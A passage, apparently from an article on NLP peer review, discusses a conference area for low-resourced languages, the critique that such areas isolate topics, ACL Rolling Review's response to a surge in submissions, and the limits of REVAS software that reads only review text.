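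Authors can now submit to an area for language diversity and low-resourced languages. This should help a paper on Oromo reach reviewers who understand the difficulties. However, Ruder and colleagues argue that separate areas isolate topics, so a paper that combines languages with fairness or interpretability may satisfy neither set of reviewers. They would prefer authors to tick every topic their paper contributes to and conferences to assign reviewers to match.

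The most recent change concerns the number of papers. After about 17,000 submissions arrived in May, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record, ACL Rolling Review (2026) introduced a new reviewing policy for submissions from October. If overworked reviewers rely more on quick objections, such as asking for another language, a lighter load might help authors who work on Turkish or Korean. The REVAS software processes only the text of the review, not the paper, so it can't determine whether the authors claimed that their method works across languages, and therefore whether a request for another language is fair.
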